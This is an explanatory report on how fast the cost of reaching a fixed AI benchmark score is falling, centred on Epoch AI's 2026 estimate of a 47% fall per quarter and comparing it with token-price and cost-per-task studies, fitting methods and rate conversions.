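# The falling cost of a fixed level of AI performance: Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and the evidence around it

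## What it means to hold AI performance fixed and track its cost

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, published *The plunging price of thought*. They estimate that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold per year.

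AI models improve so quickly that "the price of AI" has no obvious meaning, because the product changes from year to year. To measure a price trend, you have to decide what to hold constant. Emberson and Roodman hold a test score constant and look for the lowest cost at which any model available at each date could reach it. Roodman and Bye (2026) call this the "price of thought" in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI's own summary of the work. A plainer name is fixed-performance cost.

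### Tokens, list prices and reasoning

Training builds a language model, and the developer pays for it up front. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and it costs money each time someone asks a question. Epoch AI's figure concerns the price buyers pay for inference, which can be higher or lower than the seller's computing cost.

Companies sell inference by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. Each provider publishes a list price per million tokens, with one rate for input (the question and any accompanying documents) and a higher one for output. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its GPT-6 Astra model. The small GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth of that, at 10 cents and 50 cents, on OpenAI's rate card for business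 customers. On Astra, input stored from an earlier request costs a tenth of the normal rate, work that can wait in a batch costs half, and a faster mode costs double.

Reasoning models complicate the cost of output because developers train them to write out intermediate steps before answering. The customer does not see the tokens in these steps but pays for them at the output rate. A single problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers. At Astra's output price, a reply of 250 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph, costs just over one cent. If the model first generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the same reply costs 26 cents.

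Customers can partly control how many tokens a model uses through a setting called reasoning effort, which on Astra has five levels from "low" to "max". Raising the effort doesn't change the price per token, but it tends to change the quality of the answer. Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them. A single model can therefore get different scores at different costs, so anyone looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score has to compare settings as well as models.

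The cost of one question, leaving aside the discounts, is then:

cost per question = (input tokens × input price per token) + (output tokens × output price per token)

The list price alone can mislead. Suppose two models reach the same score on the same test, and Model B has lower list prices but reasons at greater length. Model B could still cost more to run because it is billed for more tokens.

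| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Output price per million tokens | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Input tokens per question | 500 | 500 |
| Output tokens per question | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of input | $0.0010 | $0.0005 |
| Cost of output | $0.0200 | $0.0320 |
| Cost per question | $0.0210 | $0.0325 |

Model B's output tokens are 60% cheaper, but each of its answers costs about 55% more. For its answers to cost no more than Model A's, they would have to use 5,125 output tokens or fewer. Real models sometimes behave like this, as Nous Research found in *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025), which compared open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) with closed ones.

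### Benchmarks and thresholds

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. Work on AI prices often uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

Newer benchmarks use tasks that are more like real work. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index that combines nine benchmarks, compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records their prices. One of the nine still consists of 3,000 short questions. Another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and automatic checks then mark each result as a pass or fail. FrontierCode 2.0 asks for 132 changes to open-source software, and a model fails a task if it misses any essential requirement. The firm has moved GPQA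 Diamond to its list of legacy tests.

A benchmark can be used to track prices only for a limited time. Until a model reaches the chosen score, there is no price to record, and once testers lose interest in the benchmark, nobody measures what new models would cost on it. Benchmarks also differ in how much work each item takes. An exam question may cost a fraction of a cent and a software task several dollars, so it makes sense to compare how fast costs fall on different benchmarks, but not the costs themselves.

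To build the series, a researcher picks a benchmark and a threshold, say 75% on GPQA Diamond. For each date, the researcher lists every model and effort setting that scores at least that well, calculates the average cost per question for each, and keeps the lowest. A new model changes the series only if it reaches the threshold for less than the previous cheapest. A model that scores 95% at twice the cost leaves the series unchanged, though the same model at low effort might still reach 75% for less than anything before it. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3, in January 2025, to 0.04 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

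### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different things.

The **price per token** is the list price, which has separate rates for input and output. In late 2026, OpenAI lists the older GPT-5.3 at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper for a job with fewer than 16 input tokens per output token, and GPT-5.3 is cheaper for a job with more. Analysts usually blend the two rates into one price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economist's price index for AI services, uses three parts input to one part output, which would put GPT-5.3 at $4.81 and GPT-6 Sol at $4.00. But some work has a very different ratio. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took in about 100 tokens for every one it produced when Artificial Analysis ran its index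 on it.

Emberson and Roodman track the **cost per question at a fixed score**. This cost can fall because providers cut their list prices. It can also fall without any change in list prices, if a new model needs half as many tokens to reach the same score or if a small, cheap model becomes good enough to replace a large one.

The **cost of running the newest model** need not fall. At its maximum effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of the 74 models in Artificial Analysis' ranking and was the most expensive of the 73 for which the firm gives a cost, at $26.54 per task. Its list prices ($8 for input and $40 for output) were four times the median for comparable models, and it used nearly four times as many output tokens as the median. Someone who always buys the best model may therefore see prices rise in a year when the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold.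 Cottier describes two simultaneous trends, in which more spending buys more ability and any given ability gets cheaper over time.

A **customer's total bill** depends on usage as well as the cost of each use. If a company's cost per query falls 13-fold in a year but it sends 30 times as many queries, its bill more than doubles. Usage has been growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. The bill also includes charges that a benchmark leaves out, such as the $10 per thousand web searches on OpenAI's rate card. Large customers may negotiate discounts, however. Zhu notes that these discounts are not in the public record, so if they have grown, the prices companies actually pay have fallen faster than list prices.

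### Converting between rates of decline

The headline fall of 47% per quarter compounds, because each quarter's fall applies to the price left after the previous quarter. What cost a dollar in January costs 53 cents after one quarter, 28 cents after two, 15 cents after three and just under 8 cents after four. The price therefore falls 12.7-fold in a year (1 ÷ 0.53⁴), which rounds to the 13-fold yearly figure. It halves about every 3.3 months. Over two years the fall is 13 × 13, or 169-fold, which Roodman and Bye compare to the sticker price of a new car going from $50,000 to $296.

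These figures are averages. The lowest cost of reaching a given score drops suddenly when somebody releases a new model or cuts a price, and stays flat in between. The 47% is the slope of a line through those steps.

Neither percentages nor multiples are much good for comparing one rate with another. Percentages bunch up near 100: yearly falls of 90% and 99% look like neighbors, although a price falling at the second rate halves in half the time. Multiples have the opposite fault and make fast declines look further apart than they are. Economists get around both problems with log points, a unit of proportional change based on natural logarithms. The size of a fall in log points is the natural logarithm of the old price divided by the new one. A 13-fold fall is about 2.56 log points. (Starting from 47% a quarter gives 2.54, and the difference is only rounding.)

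Log points can be added, whereas multiples have to be multiplied, so two years at 2.56 log points per year total 5.12. They also give "twice as fast" a clear meaning, because doubling the log points per year cuts the halving time in half. For small changes, log points are close to percentages, so a fall of 0.05 log points is about 5%, but the difference grows with the size of the change.

| Fall per year | Share of price left after a year | Fall per quarter | Time to halve | Log points per year |
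|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (40%) | 0.60 | 12% | 16 months | 0.51 |
| 5-fold | 0.20 | 33% | 5.2 months | 1.61 |
| 10-fold | 0.10 | 44% | 3.6 months | 2.30 |
| 12.7-fold (Epoch AI's 47% per quarter) | 0.079 | 47% | 3.3 months | 2.54 |
| 100-fold | 0.01 | 68% | 1.8 months | 4.61 |
| 900-fold | 0.001 | 82% | 1.2 months | 6.80 |

The choice of unit can change how a result looks. Cottier gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for the fall in price at a given level of performance, which looks very wide. In log points the range is 2.2 to 6.8 a year, so the fastest decline was about three times as fast as the slowest. Roodman and Bye put the drop from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna at 725-fold, or 6.6 log points, in under a year and a half. That is at least 80-fold a year, far above Epoch AI's own average, which is a reason not to treat that pair of models as typical.

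Zhu's main estimate, for January 2025 to July 2026, is a fall of 0.51 log points a year, a fifth of Epoch AI's rate. The two rates share a unit but measure different quantities. Zhu's tracks the list price per token, adjusted for model capability, and doesn't include how many tokens a model needs to finish the job.

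## How Epoch AI measured the cost and what it found

Epoch AI derived its 47% figure from price series for five benchmarks over the past three years. Emberson and Roodman published their data and code, so other researchers can rerun the calculation with different scores or tests.

### The benchmarks and the scores held fixed

The main benchmark is GPQA Diamond, the science exam. Its 198 questions are the hardest in GPQA, a larger set meant to be "Google-proof". Experts with PhDs get 65% of the Diamond questions right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

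Epoch AI's main threshold on this exam is 81.25%, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Epoch AI probably chose this number because it lies three quarters of the way from random guessing to a perfect score (25 + 0.75 × 75). A model needs 161 correct answers to reach it in a single run.

Human experts score well below this threshold, and the best current models clear it easily. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3% at its "xhigh" effort setting and gets 96.1% at "max", a difference of less than half a question. A threshold well below the top scores suits a price series, because many models of different sizes can pass it and the series can track the cheapest. At a threshold of 96%, GPT-6 Astra would be the only model in the ranking to qualify, so the "lowest cost" would be whatever OpenAI charges for it.

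Two of the other tests, FrontierMath and chess puzzles, require solvers to produce their own answers rather than choose from a list. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, many at research level, with final answers that a program can check. In a chess puzzle, the solver has to find the best move in a given position. Guessing scores almost nothing on either test, so 25% on FrontierMath is a real achievement, whereas random guessing would score about that on GPQA Diamond.

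Whether a model clears a threshold depends partly on how the tester runs the benchmark. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the scores. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65%. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI believes the gap came from differences in settings that testers often don't publish, such as the wording of the prompt or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

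A gap of that size can determine whether a model counts in a price series. With a threshold of 60%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a candidate for the lowest price by Anthropic's figure but not by Epoch AI's. It helps if one tester runs every model in the same way. Epoch AI does this for its in-house benchmarks, which include GPQA and FrontierMath, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

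Luck is a smaller problem, though it tends to push the price down. A model that would average 80% over many attempts can have up to a one-in-three chance of getting 161 answers right in a single run. If a dozen cheap models are just below the threshold, one of them will probably pass by luck, and that model then sets the price because the method keeps only the lowest cost. Averaging 16 runs cuts this kind of noise to a quarter, or at most about 0.7 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

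### Mathematics gets cheaper faster than games

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost falls by about 39–43% per quarter for game-based puzzles and 50–52% for mathematics, compared with the 47% average. The other columns below are calculated from the quarterly rates.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Log points per year | Time to halve | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, low end | 39% | 7.2-fold | 1.98 | 4.2 months | 380-fold |
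| Games, high end | 43% | 9.5-fold | 2.25 | 3.7 months | 850-fold |
| Average | 47% | 12.7-fold | 2.54 | 3.3 months | 2,000-fold |
| Mathematics, low end | 50% | 16-fold | 2.77 | 3.0 months | 4,100-fold |
| Mathematics, high end | 52% | 18.8-fold | 2.94 | 2.8 months | 6,700-fold |

In log points, the fastest of these rates is only about one and a half times the slowest. That is fairly close agreement for tests with so little in common, so the steep fall is unlikely to be specific to one test. But small differences in a quarterly rate compound, and after three years at these rates, the total fall at the top of the mathematics range is almost 18 times the fall at the bottom of the games range.

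One plausible reason for the difference is that AI developers work hard on mathematics, where they can check answers automatically and progress attracts attention, but have less commercial reason to make a small model good at chess. If so, the cost of a skill falls fastest where developers are trying to improve it, and the 47% average would be too high for skills that nobody is working on.

The average also depends on which benchmarks are included. If all five counted equally, replacing one mathematics test with another game would lower the average fall from 47% to about 45% per quarter, and the yearly fall from 13-fold to 11-fold. Using only games would give a yearly fall of about 8-fold. The fall is steep in every case, but small differences, such as that between 11-fold and 13-fold, are not reliable.

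The cost can fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, it changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, TechSpot reports. Someone with a difficult mathematics problem would have saved almost nothing by waiting a few months during the flat period, but a great deal by waiting until that summer.

With a series like this, the measured rate is also sensitive to when the data end. If a price stays flat for five quarters and the average decline over six quarters is 50% per quarter, the whole 64-fold fall must have happened in the last quarter. An analyst who stopped one quarter earlier would have reported no decline. Pooling several benchmarks reduces this sensitivity because their sudden drops come at different times, but there are only five benchmarks.

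### The fall slows as a score gets older

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They describe this as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages. In log points, the rate drops from 1.08 to 0.39 per quarter, so the later decline is little more than a third as fast. The time the cost takes to halve rises from just under two months to more than five.

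Roodman and Bye's tentative explanation is that the first company to reach a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium for it, until rivals and better technology drive the price down. This decline slows over time.

The same pattern could appear without any premium. The first model to reach a difficult score is often one of the largest and most expensive on the market, because it relied on size and long reasoning to get that score. Developers then find that a much smaller model can match it, which produces a large but one-time saving. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what each model costs the seller to run. If sellers charge a premium, profit margins on a new ability should start high and shrink. If the savings come from smaller models, margins could stay the same while the cost of serving the model falls.

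The effect of a score's age is also hard to separate from the effect of its easiness. A score that models first reached in 2024 is easy by 2026 standards. Prices may fall slowly for easy tasks whatever their age, because the cheapest models can already do them and there is little left to save. Three years of data allow only a limited check of this.

A single average rate misdescribes how the cost of any particular ability falls. Suppose a task costs $100 when a model can first do it. The table below compares a constant fall of 47% per quarter with one that starts at 66% per quarter and slows to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye give only the starting and two-year rates, so the table assumes a steady slowdown between them, measured in log points, and a constant 32% afterward.

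| Time since a model could first do the task | Cost at a constant 47% per quarter | Cost at 66% slowing to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $53.00 | $35.51 |
| 6 months | $28.09 | $13.75 |
| 1 year | $7.89 | $2.67 |
| 18 months | $2.22 | $0.73 |
| 2 years | $0.62 | $0.29 |
| 3 years | $0.05 | $0.06 |

After a year, a forecast based on the average rate would put the cost of the new ability about three times too high. The gap then closes, and toward the end of the third year the average rate gives the lower price. On these assumptions, 47% is the right rate only for a score that is about 15 months old. A faster rate is better for predicting how soon a new ability will become cheap, and a slower one, closer to 5-fold a year than 13-fold, is better for budgeting for work that models have done well since 2024.

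The average rate of price decline can also shift when the mix of new and old scores in the data changes. Epoch AI also maintains a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Faster progress adds more newly reached scores, and those are the ones whose prices fall rapidly. The average decline could therefore speed up even if prices fell no faster than before for scores of any given age.

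### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

Epoch AI's lead example, the price drop from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, uses a slightly lower threshold on GPQA Diamond of 75%, or 149 correct answers. The whole exam cost about $59 with o3, at 30 cents a question, and 8 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.0004 a question. At the list price of the newer GPT-6 Luna, $0.0004 buys 800 output tokens. The rounded prices give a 750-fold fall, so the published figure of 725 presumably comes from unrounded ones.

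The starting point contains a mistake. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025. TechSpot and the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, also give January. But the model OpenAI released that day was o3-mini, a smaller relative. Epoch AI's own table of leading models lists o3's release date as April 16, 2025.

So either the date or the name of the model is wrong. If the model was o3, the 725-fold fall took at most 15 and a half months instead of almost 18. The yearly rate would then be at least 160-fold instead of at least 80-fold, and Epoch AI has understated the speed of its best example. If the model was o3-mini, the dates are right and the lower rate stands. The error should make very little difference to the 47% average, since moving one model by two and a half months barely changes a trend covering three years and five benchmarks.

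The example is extreme with either date. At 47% per quarter, a price falls about 45-fold in 18 months. Even the slowing path in the table above, which starts much faster, gives only a 136-fold fall. The choice of endpoints partly explains the difference. The comparison starts at a price of 30 cents and ends when a far cheaper model arrived, so it starts before one price drop and ends just after another. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the same calculation would have given a smaller fall over almost the same period.

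### Three measured years and two estimated ones

Roodman and Bye apply the 13-fold yearly fall to two periods. The 47% figure comes from benchmark costs they calculated for the past three years. They also write that prices have fallen at this pace for five years, based on what they call "coarser evidence". The longer period starts in November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3 and, by their account, the commercial sale of language-model inference began. TechSpot describes the figures from before 2023 as estimates that draw on research and extrapolated trends.

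A fall of 47% per quarter compounds to about a 2,000-fold fall over three years and a 330,000-fold fall over five. The additional factor of 160 from the two extra years depends entirely on the coarser evidence. Stewart reproduces a chart comparing AI with older technologies, in which the AI line is labelled 2021–26 and so includes the estimated years.

No model on sale in 2021 could have scored 81.25% on GPQA Diamond at any price, so there is no cost to look up for that year. Even within the measured period, the record for high scores starts late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models in October 2024, averaged only 55% on this exam in Epoch AI's runs. The early part of the three-year trend therefore has to come from lower scores or easier tests. Epoch AI has a chain of overlapping series, each starting when a model first reaches a given score, rather than a single task whose price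 it followed from 2023 to 2026.

### What a benchmark price leaves out

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for the market cost of AI and for how that cost compares with the prices of other technologies. They think their numbers are reasonably representative but warn against treating them as exact.

The result is about exam scores, and two models with the same score on a science exam can differ a great deal in other ways. Tabarrok reads it more broadly, as evidence that "a given level of intelligence" now costs far less to run. But GPT-5.6 Luna might or might not be an adequate replacement for o3 in legal research or in fixing software. Only some of the models that score 75% on the exam also match o3 at everything else, so the cheapest full replacement can't cost less than the cheapest model with that score. The price of replacing o3 completely has therefore probably fallen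 by less than 725-fold.

Part of a cheap model's score may also come from test questions that leaked into its training data. Zhu found that excluding benchmarks with signs of such leaks considerably changed a price index for AI.

Readers of Roodman and Bye's summary raised two further objections in the comments. One reader, posting as Mira, argued that open-ended work involves failed attempts that someone has to repeat, software to check the output, and a person who approves it, as well as the model's answer. Mira expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This holds wherever human time is a large part of the cost. If a job needs $1 of AI and $1 of a person's time, a 13-fold fall in the price of the AI cuts the total by less than half, from $2 to $1.08.

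The other objection, from Nils Lehr, is that AI companies run large losses with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices comes from subsidizing users. Lehr guesses that the curve would be much flatter if Epoch AI added those losses back in. Subsidies could explain some of the fall, but only if they have grown, because a subsidy that covers a constant share of the cost doesn't change the rate at which prices fall. If companies charged the full cost of inference in 2023 and half of it in 2026, the underlying cost would have fallen about 1,000-fold over the three years instead of 2,000-fold, which is still 10-fold a year. If they charged a tenth of the cost in 2026, the underlying fall would be about 6-fold a year.

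## Other studies that hold a benchmark score fixed

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Other estimates range from about 3-fold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers priced different things, followed different scores and tracked them for different lengths of time.

### Estimates that priced tokens

Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI published an earlier estimate in March 2025. They matched models' list prices with their scores on six benchmarks, which were GPQA Diamond, MMLU (general knowledge), two sets of mathematics problems, HumanEval (coding), and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Each time a new model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, they fitted a straight line over time to the logarithm of each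 new lowest price for reaching it.

Prices fell 9-fold a year on the slowest trend line, 900-fold on the fastest and 50-fold at the median. The lead example was the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, which fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model could match it for 12 cents. But GPT-4 scored only 33% on that exam, where guessing gets 25%. The 40-fold figure therefore tracks the price of scoring slightly better than chance, and is a poor guide to the price of the 81.25% score that Epoch AI used in 2026.

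Cottier and colleagues measured the price per token rather than the cost of an answer, and they left out reasoning models because their long outputs would have made the comparison misleading. Using token prices made little difference for the remaining models. At six thresholds, the researchers could also calculate the cost of running the whole benchmark, and it fell at a similar rate to the token price. The largest difference between the two rates was 200-fold against 400-fold a year, which is only 5.3 against 6.0 in log points.

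Researchers at Tsinghua University also priced tokens in their 2025 paper on the "Densing law", which holds that the model size needed for a given ability shrinks exponentially. The blog post *A price list for 2036* recounts their example. In December 2022 the cheapest model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by August 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached that level for 7.5 cents. The price fell 267-fold, halving every 2.6 months, or falling about 25-fold a year.

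The 7.5 cents appears to be Google's price for input alone. The same model costs 13 cents under Epoch AI's blend of input and output prices, which would make the fall about 150-fold and the yearly rate closer to 20-fold.

### Estimates that priced whole answers

Once reasoning models led the rankings, measuring the cost of a good score required counting tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, a revision of a November 2025 paper, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by prices from Artificial Analysis pages saved by the Internet Archive. This gave them the cost of running a benchmark once, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025.

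They covered GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice exams for a hard American high-school mathematics contest. They had only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software.

Their main method doesn't fix a single threshold. It fits one equation to all the scores on a benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

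The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c is the rate at which cost changes over time between models with the same score. For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

The cost of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7-fold on the mathematics papers (5.3 to 25.9) and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 to 32). The study summarizes these rates as 5- to 10-fold a year. The intervals are wide, and the one for SWE-bench Verified extends below 1, so the data can't rule out that the cost rose on that benchmark. Epoch AI's later average of 13-fold is just above the GPQA Diamond interval and well within the mathematics one.

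Two coding benchmarks point to faster falls in cost. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and a model gets five attempts at each, with feedback in between. In the summer of 2025 its creator ran all the major models that developers still offered, going back to 2023, and recorded the average cost per task. GPT-4, from June 2023, cost about 60 cents. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for 0.14 cents, about 430 times less. Across score levels from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is a 65-fold fall per year.

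The same analysis of Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gave a halving time of 1.4 months. It covered only about a year of results and included few of the small models that might have reached the lower scores most cheaply.

The WeirdML series treats summer 2025 prices as if they applied on each model's release date. This matters little for closed models, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose token price changed after release. Open-weight models are a bigger concern, because many companies host them and may have charged more at first. But they affect the series mainly in 2025, so any distortion covers about half a year.

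Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, priced something slightly different, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability that an attempt is correct

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 4 cents. One that costs 3 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 3.3 cents, so it is cheaper per correct answer. The "frontier" cost-of-pass is the lowest achievable, with the cost of a human expert as the baseline.

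Erol and colleagues found that small models did the most to lower the cost of a correct answer on basic tasks, while reasoning models were needed to lower it on complex problems. Common methods of using more computation while answering usually raised the cost. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 contest.

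Cost-of-pass suits mathematics tests because they have answer keys. When a task has no answer key, someone has to work out which attempt was correct, and the formula leaves out the cost of that work.

The newest of these estimates besides Epoch AI's comes from Benjamin Dichter of CatalystNeuro, a company that makes software for neuroscience data. His *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) estimates that the cost per task at a fixed score on Artificial Analysis' overall index falls about 30-fold a year.

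The table puts all of these in one unit. Where a source gives a halving time, the yearly rate follows from it.

| Estimate | What was priced | Tasks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law paper, via *A price list for 2036* | Tokens | GPT-3.5-level performance | Dec 2022 – Aug 2024 | 25-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens, without reasoning models | Six benchmarks | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
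| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers | MATH-500 | Up to early 2025 | 24.5-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers | AIME 2024 | Up to early 2025 | 3.2-fold |
| WeirdML | Whole tasks | 19 machine-learning tasks | Mid-2023 – Aug 2025 | 65-fold (33 to 146) |
| Aider Polyglot | Whole tasks | 225 coding exercises | About a year, to mid-2025 | 365-fold (31 to 3,200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark runs | Science, mathematics, software | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5.3-, 11.7- and 4.7-fold |
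| CatalystNeuro | Whole tasks | Artificial Analysis index | Year to Aug 2026 | About 30-fold |
| Roodman for Epoch AI, 2026 | Questions | Five benchmarks | 2023 – 2026 | 13-fold |

The data in the first six rows end no later than August 2025, and the prices come from models that are long out of date.

### Tokens and the age of a score

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with the total cost of running them on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more to run, which implies that it used about seven times as many tokens.

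Token prices will fall faster than the cost of completing a task if the models that lower token prices also reason at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rate is so far below Epoch AI's 2025 rate. It can't be the main reason for the whole spread in rates, though, because the WeirdML rate is based on the cost of complete tasks and is still one of the faster ones.

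The choice of scores probably matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the cost of a result fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. That range, from one benchmark in one dataset, is wider than the range between most of the studies. A study that tracks mainly low scores will therefore find a slower decline than one that tracks the latest records.

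Age and difficulty are hard to separate here, as they are in Epoch AI's 2026 data. In that data, the cost of a score falls about 37-fold in its first year if the later slowdown is steady. A study that tracks scores only soon after they are first reached could therefore report a 30- or 40-fold fall without contradicting Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

Costs may also have fallen unusually fast in 2024. When Cottier and colleagues removed all data from before January 2024, their median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates rose even for scores that models had reached before then. They warned that it was unclear whether such fast declines would last. Neither Gundlach and colleagues, whose data start in April 2024, nor Epoch AI in 2026 found an average rate close to 200-fold a year.

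Some of that burst may not have been real, because developers seem to have used their knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024, as Cottier and colleagues note.

### Few points and short periods

The 2025 analysis fitted a line only to thresholds with at least four prices, each lower than the last. This sensibly avoids fitting a line to two points, but it also excludes any score whose price had dropped only once or twice. The 50-fold median is therefore likely to be too high for benchmark scores in general. Quoting only the top of the range, as people often do with the 900-fold figure, makes this bias much worse.

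That figure evidently comes from GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, which has the steepest line in Epoch AI's data. Four prices over seven months determine it:

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 | 61% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

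Phi 4 only just qualified. If it had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents would have taken its place over the next two months, and the same regression would have given roughly 150-fold a year. A one-point difference is well within the noise, since Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's scores on this exam differed by an average of 2.9 points for the models both had tested.

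Longer price series show less extreme declines. The longest in the 2025 data tracks the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, which fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024. The fitted rate of decline is about 12-fold a year, very close to what Epoch AI found in 2026 with a different method and newer models.

In the Densing law example, the estimated yearly price drop depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, a tenth of the price three months earlier. Measuring from then instead of from December 2022 reduces the yearly drop from 25-fold to about 10-fold.

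Dichter reports a more extreme case. The index score that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. At that pace, the cost would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year, a hundred times Dichter's own yearly figure.

### Three lines through the same data

After choosing the data, the analyst still has to choose how to fit the trend line. WeirdML's creator tried three methods. Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and attributes all the scatter to cost. Reverse regression does the opposite. The third method (Deming regression for WeirdML, and a close relative for Aider Polyglot) divides the scatter between dates and cost.

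| Fit | WeirdML: time to halve | WeirdML: fall per year | Aider Polyglot: time to halve | Aider Polyglot: fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (scatter in cost) | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Scatter in both | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| Reverse (scatter in dates) | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

The three fits would agree if every point lay exactly on a line, and they differ more as the points scatter further from it. The ratio of the shortest halving time to the longest equals R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. R² is 0.70 for WeirdML and 0.42 for Aider Polyglot, so a steady trend accounts for less than half of the variation in the Aider costs.

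WeirdML's creator chose the middle fit for the headline figure. The ordinary fit seems better for predicting what a score will cost on a given date, because release dates are public and exact. Epoch AI also used it for its 2025 figures. With the ordinary fit, the two coding benchmarks agree closely, at 33-fold and 31-fold a year, and the 3,200-fold figure disappears.

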